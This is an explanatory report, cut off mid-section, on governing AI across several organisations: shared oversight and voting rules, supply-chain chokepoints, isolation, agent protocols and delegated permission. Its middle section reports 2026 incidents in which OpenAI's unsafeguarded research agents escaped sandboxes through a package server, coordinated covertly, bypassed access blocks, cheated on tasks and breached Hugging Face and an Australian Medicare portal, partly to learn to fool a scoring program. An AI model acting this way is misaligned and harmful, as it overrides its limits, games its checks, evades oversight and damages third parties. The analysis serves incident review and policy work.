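# Governing AI systems across several actors: shared oversight, isolation and interoperability

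## Who controls an AI system, and what isolation and interoperability mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in ordinary use usually depends on several organisations. One company trains the model, another owns the computers that run it, a third builds a product around it and a fourth uses the product. Outside assessors may test the system, and one or more governments have legal authority over the companies involved. Each party has only some of the power over the system. Governing the system means setting its autonomy, which is how much it may do without a person deciding each step, and settling who may inspect it, object to it or stop it. Shared oversight is an arrangement that gives these powers to more than one party.

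States also have an interest in national control, which is the power to decide how an AI system runs, on what data and under whose law. A state that wants more control can either cut systems off from foreign suppliers, users or law, or keep those ties and make them easier to replace.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat the organisations behind AI as a network in which upstream parties supply what downstream parties need. They used about 13,000 public documents to trace links among roughly 9,700 organisations. They began the search with 36 model developers, so the map is densest around those firms, and it leaves out private deals. The map shows why a single chain of suppliers is too simple a picture, because one company may rent out computers, train models and sell applications at the same time.

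### A hospital and its scheduling agent

Suppose a hospital in Europe uses an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using other software, to fill cancelled appointments. The hospital bought the agent from an integrator, a firm that assembles products from other firms' parts. The integrator built it on an American company's model, and a cloud company hosts that model in its data centres.

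When a patient cancels, the hospital's booking system notifies the integrator's software, which sends a request to the model in the data centre. The request contains standing instructions, part of the waiting list and the actions the agent can take, such as searching the staff rota or moving an appointment. If the model replies with an action, the integrator's software checks that the agent has permission, carries out the action in the booking system and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the slot is filled or the agent hands the case to a clerk.

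Contracts vary, but the powers might fall out like this:

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its training data and tests; customers' requests only where contracts allow | The model itself | The model, for every customer |
| Cloud company | Accounts and traffic; contents of requests in some set-ups | Location and capacity of the machines | The hosting service |
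| Integrator | Instructions, requests, replies and actions | Instructions, permissions, choice of model | The agent, at one hospital or all |
| Hospital | Patients, staff, bookings, complaints | Which appointments the agent may touch, and when a clerk must approve | The agent's access to its booking system |
| Outside assessor | Whatever the other parties agree to show | Nothing directly | Usually nothing; it can object or publish |
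| Governments | Whatever their law lets them demand | Conditions of sale and use | Services of companies under their authority |

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) states that a party can generally see and control only the components it manages itself. The hospital doesn't know how the developer tested the model, and the developer doesn't know that Tuesday's clinic is for children. More disclosure from the developer would only partly help, because some risks appear only once a model is placed in a particular agent with particular tools, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The makers of those tools, here the firm behind the booking system, also influence the result.

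The stops also differ in how much they affect. If a hospital revokes the agent's access, it disrupts its own clerks' work, but if a developer withdraws the model, every product built on it stops, including those that were working well.

### The problem of many hands

Suppose the agent moves an urgent follow-up scan back by three months. The urgency was recorded in a long free-text note. The integrator's software had cut the note short to save computing costs, the model treated the case as routine, and a clerk approved the change in a batch of forty.

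In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) used the name "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official responsible for a decision when many officials contribute to it in many ways. He argued for judging each person by what that person caused and could have avoided. He thought the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody, distort the idea of responsibility.

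*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains how to do this. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. "Someone else would have done it" is not a valid excuse, because it would excuse every contributor in turn. Ignorance is not a valid excuse either when it is deliberate or negligent, and it can be negligent even if the person could not foresee the exact mistake, provided that mistakes of that kind were probable. By these criteria, the integrator has a weak excuse, because any competent firm knows that cutting notes short loses information. Whoever at the hospital allowed approval in batches also has a weak excuse, while the developer has a better one.

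However, an organisation using an AI system is often honestly unaware of risks that others built into it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why this can happen. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way two suppliers' components interact, and appear only in use. Employers who buy hiring software are in a similar position to the hospital. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), they often receive high-level summaries instead of detailed documentation but are still legally liable.

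One remedy, proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), is to record which participant controls each layer of a system, from the computing hardware to the records of its conduct, and hold that participant liable for failures in that layer. This would protect the hospital from paying for defects it could not control. It works less well for the scan, where the model handled the text it received sensibly enough, the clerk followed procedure, and much of the harm came from interactions between layers. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. This approach handles interactions better, but its two questions can have different answers. For example, the developer may have the most money but know the least about the hospital.

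Thompson's own remedy is to name overseers in advance and hold them to account for monitoring the whole arrangement, whoever makes the individual mistakes. The overseers need to be both independent and knowledgeable, but these requirements conflict because much of the useful knowledge comes from insiders, on whom the overseers then depend.

### How many overseers must agree

A system with several overseers needs a rule for how many must agree before it stops. Suppose the hospital, the integrator and an outside assessor each review the agent once a week. Each misses a real problem 20% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe weeks. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

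If any one of the three can stop the agent, a problem gets through only when all three miss it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. In a safe week, the probability that none of them stops the agent is 0.95³ = 0.857. In the other 14.3% of safe weeks, at least one of them stops it needlessly.

If two must agree to stop the agent, a problem gets through when at least two of the three miss it, which happens 10.4% of the time (0.008 + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.104). False stops fall to about 0.7% (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). If all three must agree, a single miss keeps the agent running, so 48.8% of problems get through (1 − 0.8³), while false stops fall to about 0.01% (0.05³).

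The choice also depends on how common problems are. If one week in a hundred has a real problem, then over 1,000 weeks the one-vote rule catches nearly all ten problems but halts the agent needlessly about 141 times. Staff will probably start ignoring the alarms. The two-vote rule catches about nine problems, with seven needless stops, and unanimity catches five. Requiring two votes seems reasonable for a scheduling agent, because clerks can take over its work by telephone. For a system that could do irreversible harm in an afternoon, the extra false alarms may be worth tolerating. The parties can also combine the rules by letting any one of them pause the agent for a day and requiring two to keep it off.

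All of this assumes that the overseers judge independently, which is a strong assumption. Suppose all three base their reviews on the same test report from the developer. In the extreme case, they always reach the same verdict and perform the same as one overseer, missing 20% of problems and stopping 5% of safe weeks under every rule.

In a more realistic middle case, half of each overseer's errors come from the shared report. In 10% of problem weeks, the report omits the evidence and all three overseers miss the problem. In the other 90%, each misses it independently one time in nine. Each overseer still misses 20% overall, so checking their individual records would show nothing unusual. But under the one-vote rule, the share of missed problems rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%, more than twelve times the earlier figure. In the table, half of each overseer's 5% false-alarm rate likewise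 comes from the report.

| Votes needed to stop | Independent: missed / falsely stopped | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.8% / 14.3% | 10.1% / 9.8% | 20% / 5% |
| Two of three | 10.4% / 0.7% | 13.1% / 2.7% | 20% / 5% |
| All three | 48.8% / 0.01% | 36.8% / 2.5% | 20% / 5% |

When overseers read the same report, their errors overlap and they agree more often. A unanimity rule then misses fewer problems, and the one-vote rule, which people adopt for safety, loses most of its advantage. Adding a fourth or a tenth reader of the same report could not reduce the share of missed problems below 10%, but adding an overseer who reads the agent's own logs or patients' complaints could.

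### Chokepoints

These voting rules assume that whoever stops the agent does so because of evidence about the agent. But in the hospital's case, the developer, the cloud company and the integrator can each also interrupt it over an unpaid bill, a change of strategy or a government order. The supply chain therefore already works as a one-vote rule, and the hospital did not choose all the parties that hold a vote.

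In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how states come to exploit such positions. Newcomers to a network tend to connect where others already are, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections, and leaving is hard unless many members leave together. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments, grew from about 500 user firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted faster payments, but a state with authority over such a hub can also use it to collect information from what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

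To gather information through a hub on its territory and cut other countries out of it, a state also needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to give the order. Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that the United States and its allies together had what they needed to do both in financial messaging. In internet communications, the United States could gather information by itself but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries out.

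In the hospital's case, the panopticon effect would be a government obtaining records of the agent's requests, which could reveal patients' details or staff shortages. The chokepoint effect would be an order to stop serving foreigners. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an American order of June 2026 as a chokepoint closing. After that order, the developer Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide.

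Critics of the theory include the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected global networks to have several hubs and their inequalities to shrink, with dependence running in both directions. Farrell and Newman answer that finance and the internet became more centralised. The objection is stronger for AI models than for SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a hospital gains little from using the same model as neighbouring hospitals, and Farrell and Newman exempt goods that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. An American model is a chokepoint for the hospital only to the extent that the integrator cannot replace it quickly. Computing power is harder to replace. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

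Using a chokepoint also gives others a reason to find a way around it. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe paid for its own satellite system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States.

### Three kinds of isolation, and interoperability

A hospital or state that wants to escape such dependence may talk about isolating its AI systems, which can mean at least three things. Containment restricts a system's network access, so that the scheduling agent can reach only the booking system. Jurisdictional isolation cuts a system off from foreign users or foreign law, for instance by running it only through companies that are subject to European courts. Supply exclusion bars particular suppliers, for example when a health ministry forbids models from a named company or country.

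A system can have one kind without the others. The hospital's agent could be tightly contained, with no route to the open internet, and still fail if an American order forces the developer to withdraw the model. Suppose the integrator then switches to a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on a European company's machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run it without the developer, so an order to the developer can no longer switch off the hospital's copy. But the hospital now relies on a Chinese company for the next version, and if the integrator also lets the agent browse the web, the agent is less contained than before. If a ministry then banned Chinese models, the hospital might have to return to the American supplier and be exposed to American law again.

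It is therefore more useful to ask, as Woodward and Rogoyski do, which capabilities a state controls, at which layer and at what cost. Containment is the cheapest of the three for a small institution, since any organisation can practise it on its own equipment without owning a frontier model. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost no country can be independent at every layer of the AI stack, the layers on which an AI service rests, because the stack has chokepoints from minerals and chips to data and talent. It favours managed interdependence, in which a country accepts foreign dependencies but maps and spreads them. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the research institutes behind the report, take donations from Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have an interest in open markets for their services. That is a reason for some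 caution about the policy, though the chokepoints exist regardless of the funding.

Spreading dependencies requires interoperability, the ability of systems, suppliers, rules and researchers in different organisations or countries to work together. If the integrator can move the agent to another model in a week, a threat to withdraw the first model is much weaker. Common log formats would also help oversight, since an assessor could read the hospital's own records and rely less on the developer's report. But every working connection is also a path for errors and intruders. An agent that can book appointments at any hospital through one standard interface can also disrupt appointments at all of them. Containment and interoperability conflict most directly here, and the practical compromise is to grant connections one at a time. For example, the agent might be allowed to read a neighbouring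 hospital's rota but change only its own hospital's.

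## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents that the American developer OpenAI was running internally entered other organisations' systems at least twice. In June, an agent on a research task got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the hospital in the earlier example, which had chosen its agent and could revoke its access, Hugging Face and the Australian government had no part in running these agents. They could close their own systems, but they couldn't inspect the agents or switch them off, and they depended on OpenAI for an explanation.

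### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program to retrieve a hidden answer. To find the limits of the models' ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that stop its public products from doing such work. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package server that OpenAI shared across many research projects.

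According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found previously unknown flaws in the package server and used it to reach the internet. They also left notes for one another on the server, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and a smaller part came from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. The timeline below draws mainly on the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

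| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange notes through the package server and reach the internet | One internal OpenAI team sees signs of both |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's security responders |
| 4–7 July | Agents' activity crashes the server; OpenAI takes it offline, makes fixes and resumes testing | OpenAI's responders, and the server software's maker from 6 July |
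| 8–10 July | Agents regain internet access, enter another company's hosted application and find exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects an intruder that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, though not who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Neither company knows of the link |
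| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads it to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI states publicly that its models were responsible | The public |

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained production credentials and some internal data. GPT-5.6 agents also copied a small amount of private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

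Hugging Face worked out much of this before it knew whose agents they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Safety filters on the commercial models they tried first blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender analysing attack commands from an attacker writing them. OpenAI had removed such safeguards for the attacking agents. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. Hugging Face later joined an OpenAI programme that gives trusted security teams fuller access to OpenAI's models (OpenAI, 2026).

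The two companies discovered that their incidents were linked only by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and reported that it had found the address of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation. The companies might have found the link on 17 July if they had compared such records that day. The worst of the intrusion at Hugging Face was over by then, but the agents were still active inside OpenAI's network, where they gained control of a research cluster on 19 July.

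OpenAI was the only party that could have stopped the agents themselves, and it had several chances. The responders on 27 June had worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Yet the leaders who handled the crash on 5 July didn't understand that the agents were communicating. OpenAI therefore had these facts more than a week before the intrusion, but the people deciding whether to resume testing did not, which is an example of the problem of many hands within a single company.

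On 28 July, OpenAI announced that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. At the time, more than two weeks after the activity, OpenAI was still notifying the services' owners.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident came first but took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

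| Date (2026, Australian time) | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the entry after reviewing old runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws | OpenAI; nobody at the agency notices the email |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | Services Australia's security team |
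| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | Services Australia |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Central government |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement makes the news | The public |

According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the agent bypassed repeated access blocks. It read some of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reported that Albanese said only that nobody believed "at this stage" that the agent had reached personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack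 of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident may also have compromised three other government systems.

About 92 days passed between the entry and the news reaching the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the entry and at least 29 more to report it. The report then took nine days to pass through the Australian government. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His complaint is fair about the 29 days, but the longest delay came from OpenAI not knowing what its agent had done.

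The form of the notice also caused delay. OpenAI's email had the subject "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for public tips, which is how an independent researcher might report a flaw. It did describe what the model had done, but a government would expect to hear about an intrusion through a senior contact. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* later judged both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which assumed malicious attackers. Officials weren't sure whether an intrusion by a research agent was something new, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond the technical repair.

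### What containment did and did not achieve

Containment is meant to limit an agent's autonomy whatever it tries to do. In the Hugging Face case, containment stopped some attempts. For example, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's first attempt to reach the internet, and Hugging Face's internal permissions kept a GPT-5.6 agent from getting further into its systems. But the agents had a lot of computing time and could keep trying.

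The main weakness was the package server, a permitted tool inside the isolated environment that had its own internet connection. Whoever controlled the server could reach the internet. It also connected agents that were supposed to be separate. Once one agent had found a route out, it could leave instructions for hundreds of others, so one failure defeated the isolation of many test runs. Three overseers who rely on the same report have much the same problem. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, and its technical report recommends several independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat all of them.

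OpenAI had also relied on containment without closely watching what the agents did inside it. It had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting, but it didn't run them on these tests. In August, it estimated that the monitoring it had by then would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had already studied the incident and improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. Even so, the agents wrote openly about attacking an outside company, so a much weaker monitor might have caught them.

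Full isolation would not have suited the Medicare task, because an agent that researches public spending has to visit websites. The limits that matter are on what the agent may do when a site refuses it. A rule that it must stop after a refusal is easy to state, but someone has to check that the agent follows it, and in OpenAI's case that means checking across billions of runs.

OpenAI changed how it isolates, monitors and trains its models. It shut down the research model, restricted access to its weights and began moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes with tighter internet controls. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in an evaluation. It is also training agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents that have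 no authority to give them. These measures delayed some of its work. OpenAI paused some training and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run.

The most important change may be that staff must now pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff who were unsure would have to stop it, provided that the system rated the alert severe enough. This will cause more needless stops, but pausing a test is far less disruptive than pausing a hospital's booking system. OpenAI's own staff still have sole power to stop a run, and the new rules give an affected company such as Hugging Face no way to demand a pause.

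### Who had to be told

According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used wiki sites as message boards, but only after Reuters had reported that a swarm of them had taken over a German wiki (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

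Companies made these disclosures largely by choice. The law that came closest to covering them was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these include a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Large developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. Brookings gives the limit as 24 hours when there is an imminent public threat.

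OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was hurt. California's government concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames this on the narrowing of the law. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

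A lower threshold would have helped only partly, because SB 53 was designed to inform the state. Reports go to a Californian office, which may share them with the governor, the legislature or the federal government. They are also exempt from the state's public-records law, according to a copy of the bill from the law firm Sidley. OpenAI could therefore have complied fully while Hugging Face and the Australian government heard nothing. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models.

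Australia's existing data-breach scheme didn't fit either. It requires organisations subject to the Privacy Act to notify the people affected by a breach. The privacy regulator, OAIC (2024), was applying it, for example, to MediSecure, a company that had itself been breached. The scheme protects personal information, and the Medicare agent apparently reached none. It also isn't designed to make a foreign developer tell a government about an intrusion by the developer's software.

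On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly meet this definition, and the Medicare entry probably would too. OpenAI's security team had already recorded the Medicare entry by then, and Services Australia didn't receive the email until 20 days later.

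Australia's review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of incidents including misaligned behaviour (an AI system pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) and intrusions by agents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but accepting them created no reporting duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation could follow from 2027.

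How much a reporting deadline helps depends on when it starts. If Australia had already had a 15-day limit running from discovery, like California's, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare entry by 27 August, since it had recorded the entry by 12 August. That would have saved 14 days out of 92. The limit would have saved no time in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI contacted the company within about a day of finding the evidence. A deadline that starts at discovery can also weaken the incentive to look, so it needs to be paired with a duty to monitor, which is the more valuable part of OpenAI's proposal to California.

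Enforcement across borders is harder because Australia would be imposing duties on a company that trains its models in another country. The review recommends encouraging frontier developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia so that the government has more leverage over them. In the meantime, both sides could name a contact and agree on a format for urgent notices without legislation. These steps would have saved some of the nine days that the Australian government lost.

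### Rogue models or human failure

Many news reports said the models had "gone rogue". Critics objected that this wording shifts the blame from the company to its software. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that OpenAI's first announcement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

There's good evidence that the models' own behaviour mattered. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Some agents wrote that doing so was arguably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others read the same message board and declined to join in. Most already had the answers to their tasks, which they had obtained by cheating. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents' reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to reject such answers, and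 that the outside review found they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make the check they were trying to evade. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

But people at OpenAI had created most of the conditions for this. They gave the models hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved, and a lot of computing time. They left out the usual safeguards and monitors. Training had also rewarded the main model for searching its surroundings for hidden files and shortcuts. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. Experts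 interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) likewise argued that established security controls can largely contain such agents.

Under Thompson's criteria for responsibility, OpenAI's excuse of ignorance weakened over time. In early May, few people would have predicted that agents would build a message board on a package server. By 7 July, OpenAI had seen agents do this, reach the internet and take over the server, and it resumed testing anyway. The agents regained internet access a day later. Another escape of some kind had already become likely when testing resumed, so OpenAI didn't need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

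The speed of that second escape is also the best argument against treating the affair as ordinary carelessness. OpenAI's staff closed the known holes and went back to work, as a security team normally would, but the agents then found new ones. The Medicare case weakens the critics' position for a different reason: that agent had a research task and no instruction to hack anything. But it also lacked the usual safeguards, so its behaviour is not evidence of how a fully protected agent would have acted.

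The models' behaviour seems to explain why such tests need strong safeguards, and people's decisions why those safeguards were missing. The decisions matter more for assigning duties, because OpenAI could have changed them in June. But better safeguards won't prevent every intrusion at this scale. If, for illustration, one run in a million led to an intrusion, a billion runs would produce 1,000 intrusions, and cutting that rate a hundredfold would still leave ten.

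Criminal law doesn't yet deal well with those ten. Hutchins pointed out that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack anyone. Australia is considering changes to its criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). An offence of that kind could let prosecutors focus on the precautions a company took, without having to prove that anyone intended the intrusion.

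## Agents that act across companies: identity, delegated authority and common protocols

Many companies want outside agents to use their systems, because those agents bring bookings and payments, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems uninvited. Before letting an agent in, a company needs to know whose agent it is and what that person allowed it to do. Common protocols, shared rules for exchanging messages between programs, let agents from different companies work together. They do less to establish identity and permission, and they can't ensure that an agent uses its permission well.

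### How one company's agent uses another's

Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's AI agent to arrange a weekend in Lisbon. The agent can use an airline's software tools directly, such as its fare search, or it can hand the task to the airline's own AI agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, covers using tools directly. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers handing tasks to another agent.

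To offer its tools through MCP, the airline runs an MCP server, a program that answers requests in MCP's format. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The travel company gives its agent the server's address. If the airline requires a credential, the agent's software obtains an access token, a string of characters that proves it has permission.
2. The software asks the server for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, what it does and what information it needs, such as two cities and a date.
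3. The agent picks a tool, and its software sends a request with the tool's name, the details of the trip and the token.
4. The server checks the token, runs the search and returns the fares. The model reads them and decides what to do next.

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) requires the agent's software to name the server it wants a token for, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for another. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), servers no longer keep a session, or memory of the exchange, between requests. To keep track of a half-finished booking, the airline gives the agent a reference to send back with each request. A sample request in MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* carries the token and the tool's name, so the airline can accept one request and refuse the next.

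These checks work only if companies use them. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers by the security firm Knostic that found none had authentication. The scan is too old to describe today's servers, and many of the scanned servers may have offered nothing sensitive. But authorisation is optional in MCP, so an airline has to decide to require it.

With A2A, the airline's agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. The travel company's agent reads the card, presents whatever credential the airline requires and sends a task, such as finding a return flight for under €300. The airline's agent works on the task, perhaps sending updates, and returns a result. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let the travel company confirm who issued a card but not how well the agent finds flights.

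According to a post from the Agentic AI Foundation about one such exchange, A2A doesn't describe what the other company's agent does internally. The travel company sees the task and the result, but not which databases or further agents the airline's agent consulted. When the travel company uses MCP, its own agent chooses each tool and sees each answer. Handing over a whole task is more convenient but makes the work harder to inspect.

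The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, now hosts both protocols. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that August, and A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, including direct competitors. Huawei uses it to link its phone assistant with other companies' apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect this way.

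A common protocol saves companies a lot of work. If 20 companies all wanted their agents to work with one another's, they might need 190 separate integrations (20 × 19 / 2), one for each pair, whereas with a common protocol each company builds only one. Neutral hosting also prevents Google from changing the rules of A2A alone.

### Who gave the agent permission

The simplest way to let an agent book a flight is to give it the traveller's password and card number. The airline then can't tell the agent from the traveller, and the only limit on spending is an instruction that the agent might misread or ignore.

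*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that lets an airline verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which traveller the agent represents, and what that traveller has permitted. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, and uses a separate token for each fact. An identity provider, such as Google, issues a token that identifies the traveller. An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The traveller then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do. It should also give an expiry time or an address where others can check whether the traveller has withdrawn the permission.

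Writing down the permission is harder than signing it, because ordinary software can't enforce a useful but vague instruction like "Book somewhere nice near the beach." South and colleagues recommend setting firm limits on resources, such as which websites the agent may use and how much it may spend, and treating the rest of the instruction as guidance. An AI model can draft these limits from the traveller's words for the traveller to approve. Mistakes can still get through, because people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them, much like the hospital clerk who approved forty changes at once.

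South and colleagues suggest that when one agent passes work to another, the receiving agent should restate its permissions in precise terms for the user or the first agent to approve. Prakash proposes a stricter design in which the credential is a chain of signed blocks. The traveller's block sets a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of times that agents may pass the task on. Each agent that passes it on adds a block naming the recipient and the purpose. If any block grants more authority than the one before it, the whole chain fails verification, so no agent can pass on more authority than it has.

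Standard OAuth can't enforce this rule because, as Prakash explains, it replaces one token with another and keeps no record of the chain. In his tests, the extra checks rejected all 600 attempted attacks and added about two milliseconds to a task involving several agents, less than 0.1% of its running time. He designed both the system and the attacks, so the rejection rate is weaker evidence than the timing. Agreeing on a standard may be a bigger obstacle than the added time. *InterSAGE* (2026) compares its own design for such chains with five others, and an airline can't check a credential in a format its software doesn't support.

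A clear record of permission also has legal value. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be bound by what an agent does if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had permission. Courts developed that doctrine for human agents, and South and colleagues are unsure how it will apply to AI. They cite a case that Air Canada lost after arguing that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. If the airline in the Lisbon example could check the traveller's limits before selling a ticket, there would be less to dispute afterwards.

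### A €500 trip

Suppose the traveller authorises the travel company's agent to spend up to €500 on the Lisbon trip by 6pm on Friday. That agent authorises the airline's agent to charge up to €300 for the flight. A payment service holds the traveller's card details, so neither agent sees them. The checks might work as follows.

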